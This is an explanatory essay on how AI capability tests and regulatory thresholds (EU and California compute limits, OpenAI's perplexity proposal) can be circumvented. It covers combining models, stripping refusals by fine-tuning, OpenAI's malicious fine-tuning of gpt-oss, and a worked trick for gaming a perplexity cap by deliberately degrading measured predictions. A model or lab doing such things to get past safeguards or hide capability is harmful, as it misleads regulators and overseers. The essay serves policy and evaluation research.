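A model may pass a misuse test because it refuses harmful requests or because it isn't capable enough to carry them out. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested what happens when someone combines the two kinds of model. In one experiment, the models had to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused and never succeeded alone. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights did not refuse, but succeeded only about 3 percent of the time. Together they succeeded 43 percent of the time.

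Jones and colleagues also had each model work through the task in parts by itself, which raised Llama 2's success rate only from 2 to 3 percent. The large gain therefore came from combining two models rather than from dividing up the task. Other pairs gained less. Mixtral, another open-weight model, went from 25 percent alone to 31 percent with Claude 3 Opus, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 went from 0 to 4 percent.

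Combining a capable model with a weaker one works when the difficult parts of a task look harmless and the openly harmful parts are easy. The capable model never produces anything objectionable, so better refusal training would not help unless it also made the model refuse ordinary programmers' requests. If the hardest part is plainly harmful, the capable model can refuse it and the weaker one can't do it.

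The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and Jones and colleagues had GPT-4, rather than security experts, judge the programs. They found that success generally rose with the ability of either model. Today's open-weight models are far more capable than Llama 2.

Training an open model on a guarded model's answers can also make it more capable. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on a guarded model's answers to harmless-looking questions. This closed about 40 percent of the gap in hazardous chemistry ability between the original open model and a leading model without safeguards.

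This route changes the open model's weights but leaves the guarded model as it was when it passed its tests. The effect grew with the guarded model's ability and with the amount of training data. A developer who releases a stronger guarded model may therefore increase what others can get from open models, even if the guarded model's filters catch every dangerous answer.

### From "the model passed" to "the system is within the limit"

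A developer who relies on a test of the bare model is making an argument like this:

1. The model scored below the cut-off.
2. The test brought out the most that the model can do.
3. Users will give the model no more tokens, tools or attempts than the testers did.
4. Nothing that users combine with the model will supply what it lacks.
5. Therefore the system in use will stay within the limit.

The score is usually accurate for the questions the testers asked, but the format of a safety test can change the score a great deal. On Gringras's flattery test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33 points higher when it wrote its own answers than when it chose from a list.

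It is harder to show that a test brought out the most a model can do. Testers can raise the token limit until the score stops improving, as it did on HealthBench. That is good evidence that they found the model's best score with the scaffold they used, but another scaffold might do better. On the cyber tasks, the score was still rising at the token limits evaluators normally use, so a low score there may only mean that the limit was too low.

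Who runs the model partly determines whether users will stay within the testers' conditions. A provider can cap the tokens and choose the tools on its own service, but a customer can pay for more attempts or build a scaffold outside it. Nobody can impose a cap on an open-weight model. Prices may also fall enough that a hobbyist can later afford a budget that only a government can afford this year. A model can then exceed the limit in use without having changed since the test.

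The assumption about combinations is the weakest. Jones and colleagues' two models each rarely succeeded at the task alone, but together they succeeded in almost half of the attempts. To defend the assumption, a tester would have to try the model with other available models, and their number grows with every release.

A test of the bare model can still support the narrower claim that the model stayed below the cut-off with the tools and number of tokens it was given. Some evaluators prefer such tests because they make models from different companies easy to compare. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that testers can keep the comparison fair by giving every model the same scaffold and reporting which scaffold they used. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by starting protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

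### Tools that anyone could use

A developer might object that search engines and programming languages are not part of the product, since they existed before the model and anyone can use them. The developer might add that a laptop would also count as dangerous if products were judged by what a user can do with them and the internet.

The objection is reasonable about blame, but it doesn't affect the measurement, because a restriction is meant to keep a capability from a user, and the user has the search engine. Public tools are also the easiest additions to predict, so a tester has less excuse for leaving them out than for missing an unusual combination.

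The laptop comparison does suggest that the tester should measure how much the model adds to what the user already has. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this marginal risk. Suppose users complete 10 percent of a set of dangerous tasks with public tools alone, and 60 percent when they also have the new model. The model adds 50 percentage points, even if it would have completed only 5 percent without the tools. If users could already complete 55 percent with an older open-weight model and the same tools, the new release adds only 5 points, and withholding it would achieve little.

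The objection also fails when the developer supplies the tools. A company that submits only the model for testing, then sells it inside an agent with a browser, a memory and a large token budget, has not tested the product it sells. If it left the agent out of the test to stay below the cut-off, the product fits the pattern as closely as a chip designed around an export limit.

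## Limits set by training compute or perplexity

Adding tools to a model does not change how many operations its training took, so a law that counts only training operations treats the model the same with or without the tools. Other improvements may raise the count, depending on how the law defines training.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, presumes systemic risk when the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable.

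In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what counts toward a model's training compute. Developers must include pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, its total includes the computation that went into the larger model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider under the Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

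California's SB 53, from 2025, sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but the law does not mention synthetic data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used 10^26. It separately covered models distilled from a model above that threshold, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

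### A model just under the European line

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. An invented model, Heron, has 100 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations.

Heron's training compute is 10 percent below the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at 250 billion operations per token, a total of only 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

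Heron's developer could make it more capable through distillation. Suppose the developer also has a model with 400 billion weights, which took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Generating 500 billion tokens of worked answers with this larger model, at two operations per weight per token, takes 4 × 10^23 operations. Training Heron on these answers takes another 3 × 10^23.

The developer could instead train Heron from the start with an algorithm three times as efficient. The same 9 × 10^24 operations would then produce a model as good as one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 operations using the old algorithm. Or users could let the finished model reason for 200,000 tokens per question instead of 10,000.

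| Change to Heron | Extra operations | EU total afterwards | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 9.0 × 10^24 | no |
| Distillation from the larger model | 7 × 10^23 | 5.97 × 10^25 | yes |
| Better training algorithm | none | 9.0 × 10^24 | no |
| Longer reasoning | about 4 × 10^16 per question | 9.0 × 10^24 | no |

Almost all of the total after distillation comes from training the larger model. Without that training, Heron's total would be 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the limit. A developer who buys the larger model's answers from a competitor may not know how much compute was used to train that model, since AI companies usually keep this figure secret.

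Under the longer-reasoning option, answering a billion questions would take 4 × 10^25 operations, more than four times as many as Heron's training took. None of these operations count, because the text goes to users. If the developer used the same text to train another model, the operations would count towards that model's total.

California's list gives a different result for distillation. If all the figures are ten times larger, Heron starts at 9 × 10^25, just below California's threshold of 10^26, and the fine-tuning brings it to 9.3 × 10^25. SB 53 mentions neither the larger model's training nor the text it generates, so Heron could stay below the threshold.

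### The Claude models below 10^26

When governments chose these thresholds, training compute had been a good guide to progress. OpenAI increased pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and has since relied much more on reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European threshold was based on 2023 technology, and he expected tens of models to exceed it within months.

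The Californian line of 10^26 operations has the opposite problem. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. Faisal (2026) reports this in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, citing *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, so Anthropic did not get below the line by leaving the later stages of training out of the count.

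When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, though he cannot see the other developers' data.

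### Designed compliance or an outgrown threshold

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations fits the pattern only if its developer chose the amount of training with that threshold in mind. Anthropic certainly knew about the threshold and could have afforded to cross it. At the speed DeepSeek's H800s reached, 10^26 operations take about 64 million chip-hours, or $129 million at $2 per hour. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

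That does not make the line the likely reason for stopping short of it. A smaller model costs less to run for millions of users, and chips that are not training one large model can run experiments or train another. Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- Ten models bunched at about 9.5 × 10^25 operations would look designed, while ten scattered between 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 would not.
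- If the law changed their behaviour, training compute should have levelled off around January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.
- A developer avoiding the line might split a training run between two models on paper, or buy synthetic data from outside to keep its computation out of the total.
- Internal planning documents would show whether engineers had wanted a longer run and lawyers had objected.

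The first two checks need a figure for every model. Anthropic's statement that many models used considerably less than 10^26 is evidence against bunching, but it is too vague to be conclusive. Its request for a lower threshold is better evidence, since a company that had designed its models to stay under 10^26 would have little reason to ask lawmakers to move the threshold below them. Anthropic also seems to have some models above 10^26. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that these include the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5. On present evidence, capable models fall below the threshold because training methods have improved. A developer who trains a model next year will know how capable a model can be while staying below the threshold, so staying below it could then be deliberate.

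Efficient training also makes large runs harder to detect. backslashN worries about proposed international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800 GPUs would need about three years and seven months for 10^26 operations, but only about 131 days for 10^25. Nesov answers that how serious this problem is depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and thinks the strongest models may still need 10^26 operations or more even with the latest methods.

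### Perplexity as a yardstick

A measure of what training achieved would register better algorithms as well as more computation. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its loss is

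L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N,

and its perplexity is e^L. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08 + 1.39) ÷ 4 = 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower loss and a lower perplexity.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss, also called log-perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of the progress needed before crossing a limit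 was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen them as safety methods improve. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not propose a first limit or say who would enforce it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

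A shared perplexity limit would need a common unit, because perplexity depends on how a developer splits words into tokens. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. If the first model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although both models predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily test all the labs on one shared dataset.

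### Objections to a perplexity limit

Kaplan's main objection is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability, because labs measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
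|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit needs an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give only a lower bound.

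Larsen and colleagues add that a lab under a cap could easily game the measure by making its model predict text badly when tested. In their example, a model that never writes the letter Z can still be very capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero.

A less conspicuous trick would get past a limit of 0.70. Suppose a developer makes a model with a true loss of 0.66 reserve 4 percent of its probability for a meaningless token. Every real token's probability falls to 96 percent of its former value, which raises the loss by −ln 0.96, or about 0.04, to just over 0.70. The model then really does meet the criterion. Restoring its original predictions takes almost no effort, because a few lines of code can discard the meaningless token and rescale the other probabilities.

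An auditor who read the training code would probably notice either trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also inspect the training data and fine-tune the model to bring out any prediction ability the lab has hidden. They are less sure about changes that could have an honest purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. A lab might do that because it works better, and raise the model's measured perplexity by accident.

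Kaplan also worries that labs under a cap could pretrain smaller models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might make the models less safe. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could meanwhile look for better pretraining methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang. If someone stole the unused methods, or a lab dropped the cap, capabilities could quickly catch up with the earlier trend.

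### The case for perplexity

Perplexity has stayed useful even as many benchmarks have become too easy for models. It also reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of training operations does not, as a member of the evaluation group METR noted in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, so perplexity should track that acceleration better than compute does.

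Mowshowitz sees little difference on OpenAI's loss graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and a large improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. A cap would have missed most of the progress up to late 2025 but caught much of what followed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss explains part of the graph's shape. OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

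Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap could slow progress. He measured the base-model perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusting for differences in how the models split text. He then fitted a linear formula to predict a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. About 52 percent of the progress (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) would therefore have continued with perplexity held constant.

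If this carries over to closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks it may not carry over, especially once a cap gives labs a reason to concentrate on other ways to improve their models. The step from GPT-4o to o3 supports his caution, because OpenAI gained 22 points in under a year with almost no change in loss. However, part of that was a one-time gain from introducing reasoning models, which Ivanov's sample leaves out.

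Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap. Even a temporary one would give safety researchers time, and labs could amend the standard as they discovered ways around it. But they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the cap. They would also like labs to limit research on pretraining algorithms.

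The two companies disagree less than their posts suggest. Pachocki's proposal already included other measurements, and Larsen and colleagues note that he listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses. Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but wants limits to rest on a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the results.

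### A number as a first filter

Training compute and perplexity miss different things:

| Change | EU training total | Perplexity of the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | rises | falls |
| Better pretraining algorithm | no change | falls |
| More reinforcement learning | rises | no change |
| More inference-time compute | no change | no change |

A regulator could set limits on both training compute and perplexity, and examine any model that crossed either one. Compute is easier to verify, because the regulator can check a developer's advance estimate against the number of chips used and how long they ran. Developers can also forecast a model's perplexity from smaller training runs, but an outsider would need access to the model to confirm the forecast.

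Training compute and perplexity are better suited to deciding which models need a closer look than which ones a lab may build. A review threshold set too low puts some harmless models through an unnecessary examination, while a misplaced cap can forbid a model like GPT-4.5 and permit one like o3. The AI Act gives developers and the Commission ways to correct such errors.

A compute filter still has to catch the capable models. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations misses most of Anthropic's releases from 2026. A threshold of 10^25 would catch more of them, but also many weaker models. That is tolerable if crossing the threshold triggers only the light duties that Heim and Koessler propose.

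## Testing what a product can become before release

Once a regulator has selected a model for closer testing, testers can try fine-tuning, better scaffolds and other changes before release, but they have to limit their effort. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so a safeguard can only make its removal burdensome. A test that allowed unlimited effort would therefore fail almost every capable model.

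### Worst-case capability at a budget

Write W(b) for the highest capability that a user can reach by any restoration route, or any combination of routes, at a cost of at most b. For users with budget b, the product passes only if

W(b) < c*.

W never falls as b rises, because a user with more money can do everything a user with less can do. The restoration cost K is the smallest budget at which W reaches c*. An ordinary inspection estimates W(0) and can underestimate it, because a user can reword a request without spending anything.

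Testers can express much of the restoration cost in dollars, using engineers' salaries and the rental price of chips. Some things, such as expert help, are harder to price. A lone criminal with $100,000 may be unable to hire a virologist without attracting attention, so the tester may also have to limit the skills the test assumes each kind of user can obtain.

### A worked example

Kestrel is a hypothetical open-weight model. A policy is meant to prevent small criminal groups from completing more than 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, so c* is 30 percent. As delivered, Kestrel attempts 5 percent of the tasks and refuses the rest. It succeeds at 24 percent of those it attempts, so it completes 0.05 × 0.24, or 1.2 percent, of the whole set.

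A user can change Kestrel in three ways:

- Removing its refusals costs $1,000, after which it attempts every task.
- A scaffold with hacking tools costs $4,000 and raises its success rate on attempted tasks from 24 to 40 percent.
- Training on hacking exercises costs $45,000 and raises that rate from 24 to 32 percent. With the scaffold as well, the rate reaches 64 percent, because the exercises also teach Kestrel to use the tools.

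To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the scaffold and the exercises leave the refusals intact.

| Changes made | Cost | Tasks attempted | Success rate on those | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Refusals removed | $1,000 | 100% | 24% | 24% |
| Scaffold | $4,000 | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Exercises | $45,000 | 5% | 32% | 1.6% |
| Refusals removed, scaffold | $5,000 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
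| Refusals removed, exercises | $46,000 | 100% | 32% | 32% |
| Scaffold, exercises | $49,000 | 5% | 64% | 3.2% |
| All three | $50,000 | 100% | 64% | 64% |

The gains from the three changes multiply, so testing them separately underestimates their combined effect. A tester who tries the changes one at a time never sees a score above 24 percent and wrongly passes the model. Adding the separate gains (22.8, 0.8 and 0.4 points) to the original 1.2 percent gives 25.2 percent, which also wrongly passes it. The scaffold seems to add almost nothing while Kestrel refuses most tasks, but it helps much more once Kestrel attempts them all.

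The table gives the whole curve of W:

| Budget | W(b) |
|---|---|
| below $1,000 | 1.2% |
| $1,000 to $4,999 | 24% |
| $5,000 to $49,999 | 40% |
| $50,000 or more | 64% |

K is $5,000, so Kestrel passes when tested against a hobbyist's budget of $2,000 and fails when tested against a criminal group's budget of $20,000. The $46,000 combination doesn't affect the curve because a much cheaper one achieves more.

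### Listing the routes and setting the budgets

To list the ways a product could regain a restricted capability, a tester can start by asking what users can change. Users may alter the product, rewrite the software around it, buy more units, combine it with another product or get help from the manufacturer. Any method that worked on an earlier product also belongs on the list for its successor.

Different kinds of product need different lists. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, a Scale Labs paper on models trained on biological data, reports that fine-tuning quickly restored some of the knowledge that developers had filtered out. In some cases a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, was enough to extract dangerous information. The list for such models should therefore include probes.

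For a chip, the relevant budget may be a large company's. Before setting the 600 GB/s limit in 2022, the US Commerce Department could have had skilled engineers train a language model on a few hundred A100s with artificially slowed links. The engineers would have needed permission to change the training software and the model, since DeepSeek later changed both.

The budget should count only what the user personally pays. Suppose someone spends $46,000 removing Kestrel's refusals and training it on the exercises, then publishes the result. The hobbyist can now complete 32 percent of the tasks for the price of a download. That is above the limit, even though W($2,000) was only 24 percent on the day of release. For an open-weight model, a tester who cares about hobbyists therefore has to consider the budget of the richest person or company likely to publish an improved version.

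### Trying the routes together

The testers should work as hard as someone who wants the dangerous capability. They need good tools, several attempts with different settings, and colleagues who know the subject.

Even so, testers can't try every combination. Three routes can be combined in 7 ways, counting each route on its own, but ten can be combined in 2^10 − 1, or 1,023. In practice, testers can start with every route the budget allows. If the score exceeds c*, they can remove one route at a time to find the cheapest combination that still exceeds it.

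Starting with all the changes at once can give a misleadingly low score if they interfere with one another. Fine-tuning sometimes damages a model's general ability, and some scaffolds make a model worse. So it also helps to test smaller combinations of changes that each supply something different the model lacks. In Kestrel's case, one change supplied willingness and another skill.

### A margin for later progress

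The result also has to hold for as long as people use the product. Suppose the cost of every route halves every h months and the product stays in use for T months. A user with budget b will eventually be able to afford what costs

b × 2^(T/h)

today. If costs halve every six months and Kestrel stays in use for two years, the hobbyist's $2,000 becomes equivalent to 2,000 × 2^4, or $32,000. W($32,000) is 40 percent, so Kestrel fails for hobbyists too.

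This formula covers only known routes becoming cheaper. To allow for new ones, the tester can also add a buffer of the kind Davidson and colleagues suggest, for example by setting the passing score at 20 percent instead of 30. Without this buffer, even a test with a large budget relies on the testers having found the best method.

The post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* gives one reason costs may fall quickly. AI companies are trying to automate AI research, so an agent may soon do the engineering that now keeps most people from fine-tuning a model. The barrier would then be mostly the price of running the agent. Better open-weight models also make those agents available to more people. Amazon's open-weight Ergo model, released in December, scored 65 percent on software tasks that Amazon (2026) had kept out of training. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from the previous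 generation of closed models, scored 55 and 41 percent.

The provider of a closed model can set T to match the date of the next test. T has no such limit for an open-weight model, because people can keep using their copies indefinitely.

A curve of capability against cost is more useful in a test report than a single verdict, because a reader who thinks criminals have $50,000 instead of $20,000 can find the result for that budget. The report should also state which known ways to regain the restricted capability the testers left out.

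### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI applied much of this method before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a process called malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated the danger from how often the released version refused harmful requests.

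Wallace and colleagues asked whether an adversary could raise the model to "High" capability, as defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. They also asked whether the release would add to the dangerous capability already available from open-weight models.

Their imagined adversary had machine-learning experts, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which few real adversaries could match, and made three altered versions:

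1. For the first, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and did as well as before on a general science test.
2. For the biology version, they also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, using public and internal biology questions. Early trials had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another model, o3, insert errors into published protocols for it to find.
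3. For the hacking version, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained solutions.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

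One biology test has long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the biology version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 percent. Despite its extra training, the biology version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols.

The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. The altered model did about as well as o3 on these on average, and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what open-weight models already offered.

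Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. No model could break through any of five simulated networks without hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Web searches helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as giving up early or misjudging how long a command would take.

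Wallace and colleagues also tried giving the model more attempts. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but an attacker inside a live network would risk being caught.

### How strong the gpt-oss result is

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered models had not reached the High level in either field. The evidence is stronger for the claim that gpt-oss added little to existing open-weight models, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the models they compared it with. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it would have if they had fine-tuned those models too.

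The claim that nobody could reach High is harder to establish. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. They also did not try restoring the text on biological hazards that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without reducing the biology data in the same way. This is some evidence that restoring the text would have gained little, but it is indirect. The experiment also used the tools of mid-2025 and included no explicit margin for better ones.

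METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 most urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those. For example, OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, a biology test whose earlier version had overestimated performance, and reran all the models on it. METR thought this test was especially important because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests that OpenAI used at the time.

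The sixth recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process", and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds or why it chose them. Readers therefore know that the altered gpt-oss usually scored below o3, but not how far either model was from c*.

OpenAI considered only those METR recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR examined a draft of the paper, transcripts and descriptions of the training data, and did no fine-tuning of its own. A nondisclosure agreement let OpenAI review METR's account before publication. METR reports that its conclusions did not change as a result, but that it removed, at OpenAI's request, a comparison between the draft and the final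 paper.

The test did not cover one plausible route. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publishes the weights. The start-up might have a larger budget than the adversary OpenAI imagined, and a criminal who downloaded its model would get the improvement without paying for the training.

OpenAI later extended the result to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that it had fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. OpenAI reasoned that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. This inference can be put in terms of W. If it costs k to turn the original model into the new one, then anything a user can do with the new model for b is also possible with the original for b + k:

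W_new(b) ≤ W_original(b + k).

A test of the original therefore covers the new model if the test's budget was large enough to include k. The start-up's model does not meet this condition if the retraining exceeded that budget.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did a similar study before releasing Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), testers used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) adds that the company ran its own tests of the released model and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested whether the model helped with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

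The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It gave no figures for the altered versions, so outsiders cannot draw the curve of W. The conclusion is still plausible because Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was already freely available, beats Inkling on all seven reasoning and coding tests in the model card. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks.

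Meta made a different choice with Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion weights. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) leaves out malicious fine-tuning because it assumes that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models. To bring out the model's ability in other ways, Meta compared several sets of standing instructions, kept the best results, and allowed ten attempts at each hacking challenge. The model solved 25 percent of one public set of challenges, while gpt-oss-120b solved 27.5 percent.

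The assumption about expertise is weak for an open-weight model, because a novice can download a copy that an expert has already altered. Meta's stronger argument is that the model did no better than existing open-weight models on these tests. But the tests compared the models as released, and the result may not hold after fine-tuning. Meta acknowledges that fine-tuning would give a fuller picture and plans to explore it in future evaluations.

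In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received additional safety training because its weights would be public, and that it met the thresholds for release in Meta's own framework. The announcement does not mention whether the tests included fine-tuned copies, and refers readers to the model card for detailed results. It also reports that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers, which matters for the budget because the need for a data centre no longer keeps the cost high for a model like this.

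Meta has also retested a model after changing only the software around it. Muse Spark Contemplating lets several agents work on a question together. Meta assessed this version separately for weapons, hacking and loss of control, and concluded in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* that the version remained at the same risk levels as Muse Spark.

### What developers have to test

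Developers have mostly chosen these budgets and methods themselves. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026) criticizes them for measuring safety privately, against their own standards, with no obligation to publish the results. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to adopt a framework for voluntary review of models before release. The order also called for a classified process to measure advanced hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Secret tests make it harder for developers to train models on the questions, but also harder for outsiders to judge whether the testers tried fine-tuning or good scaffolds.

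The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a worst-case test. Developers who sign it commit to bringing out a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers realistically could. They must also leave a safety margin for improvements after the evaluation and for shortcomings in the tests. Each developer sets its own budget and margin, so two companies could follow the code and reach different verdicts on the same model.

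In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI holds that testing of open-weight models should cover a "reasonable range" of feasible modifications, including fine-tuning. Meta's test of Code World Model would be incomplete by that standard. But deciding what is reasonable still requires setting a budget. OpenAI's seven-figure sum is a precedent for other developers, and a developer who chooses a much smaller sum should explain why richer adversaries don't matter or would gain nothing from the model.

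### Objections to testing in advance

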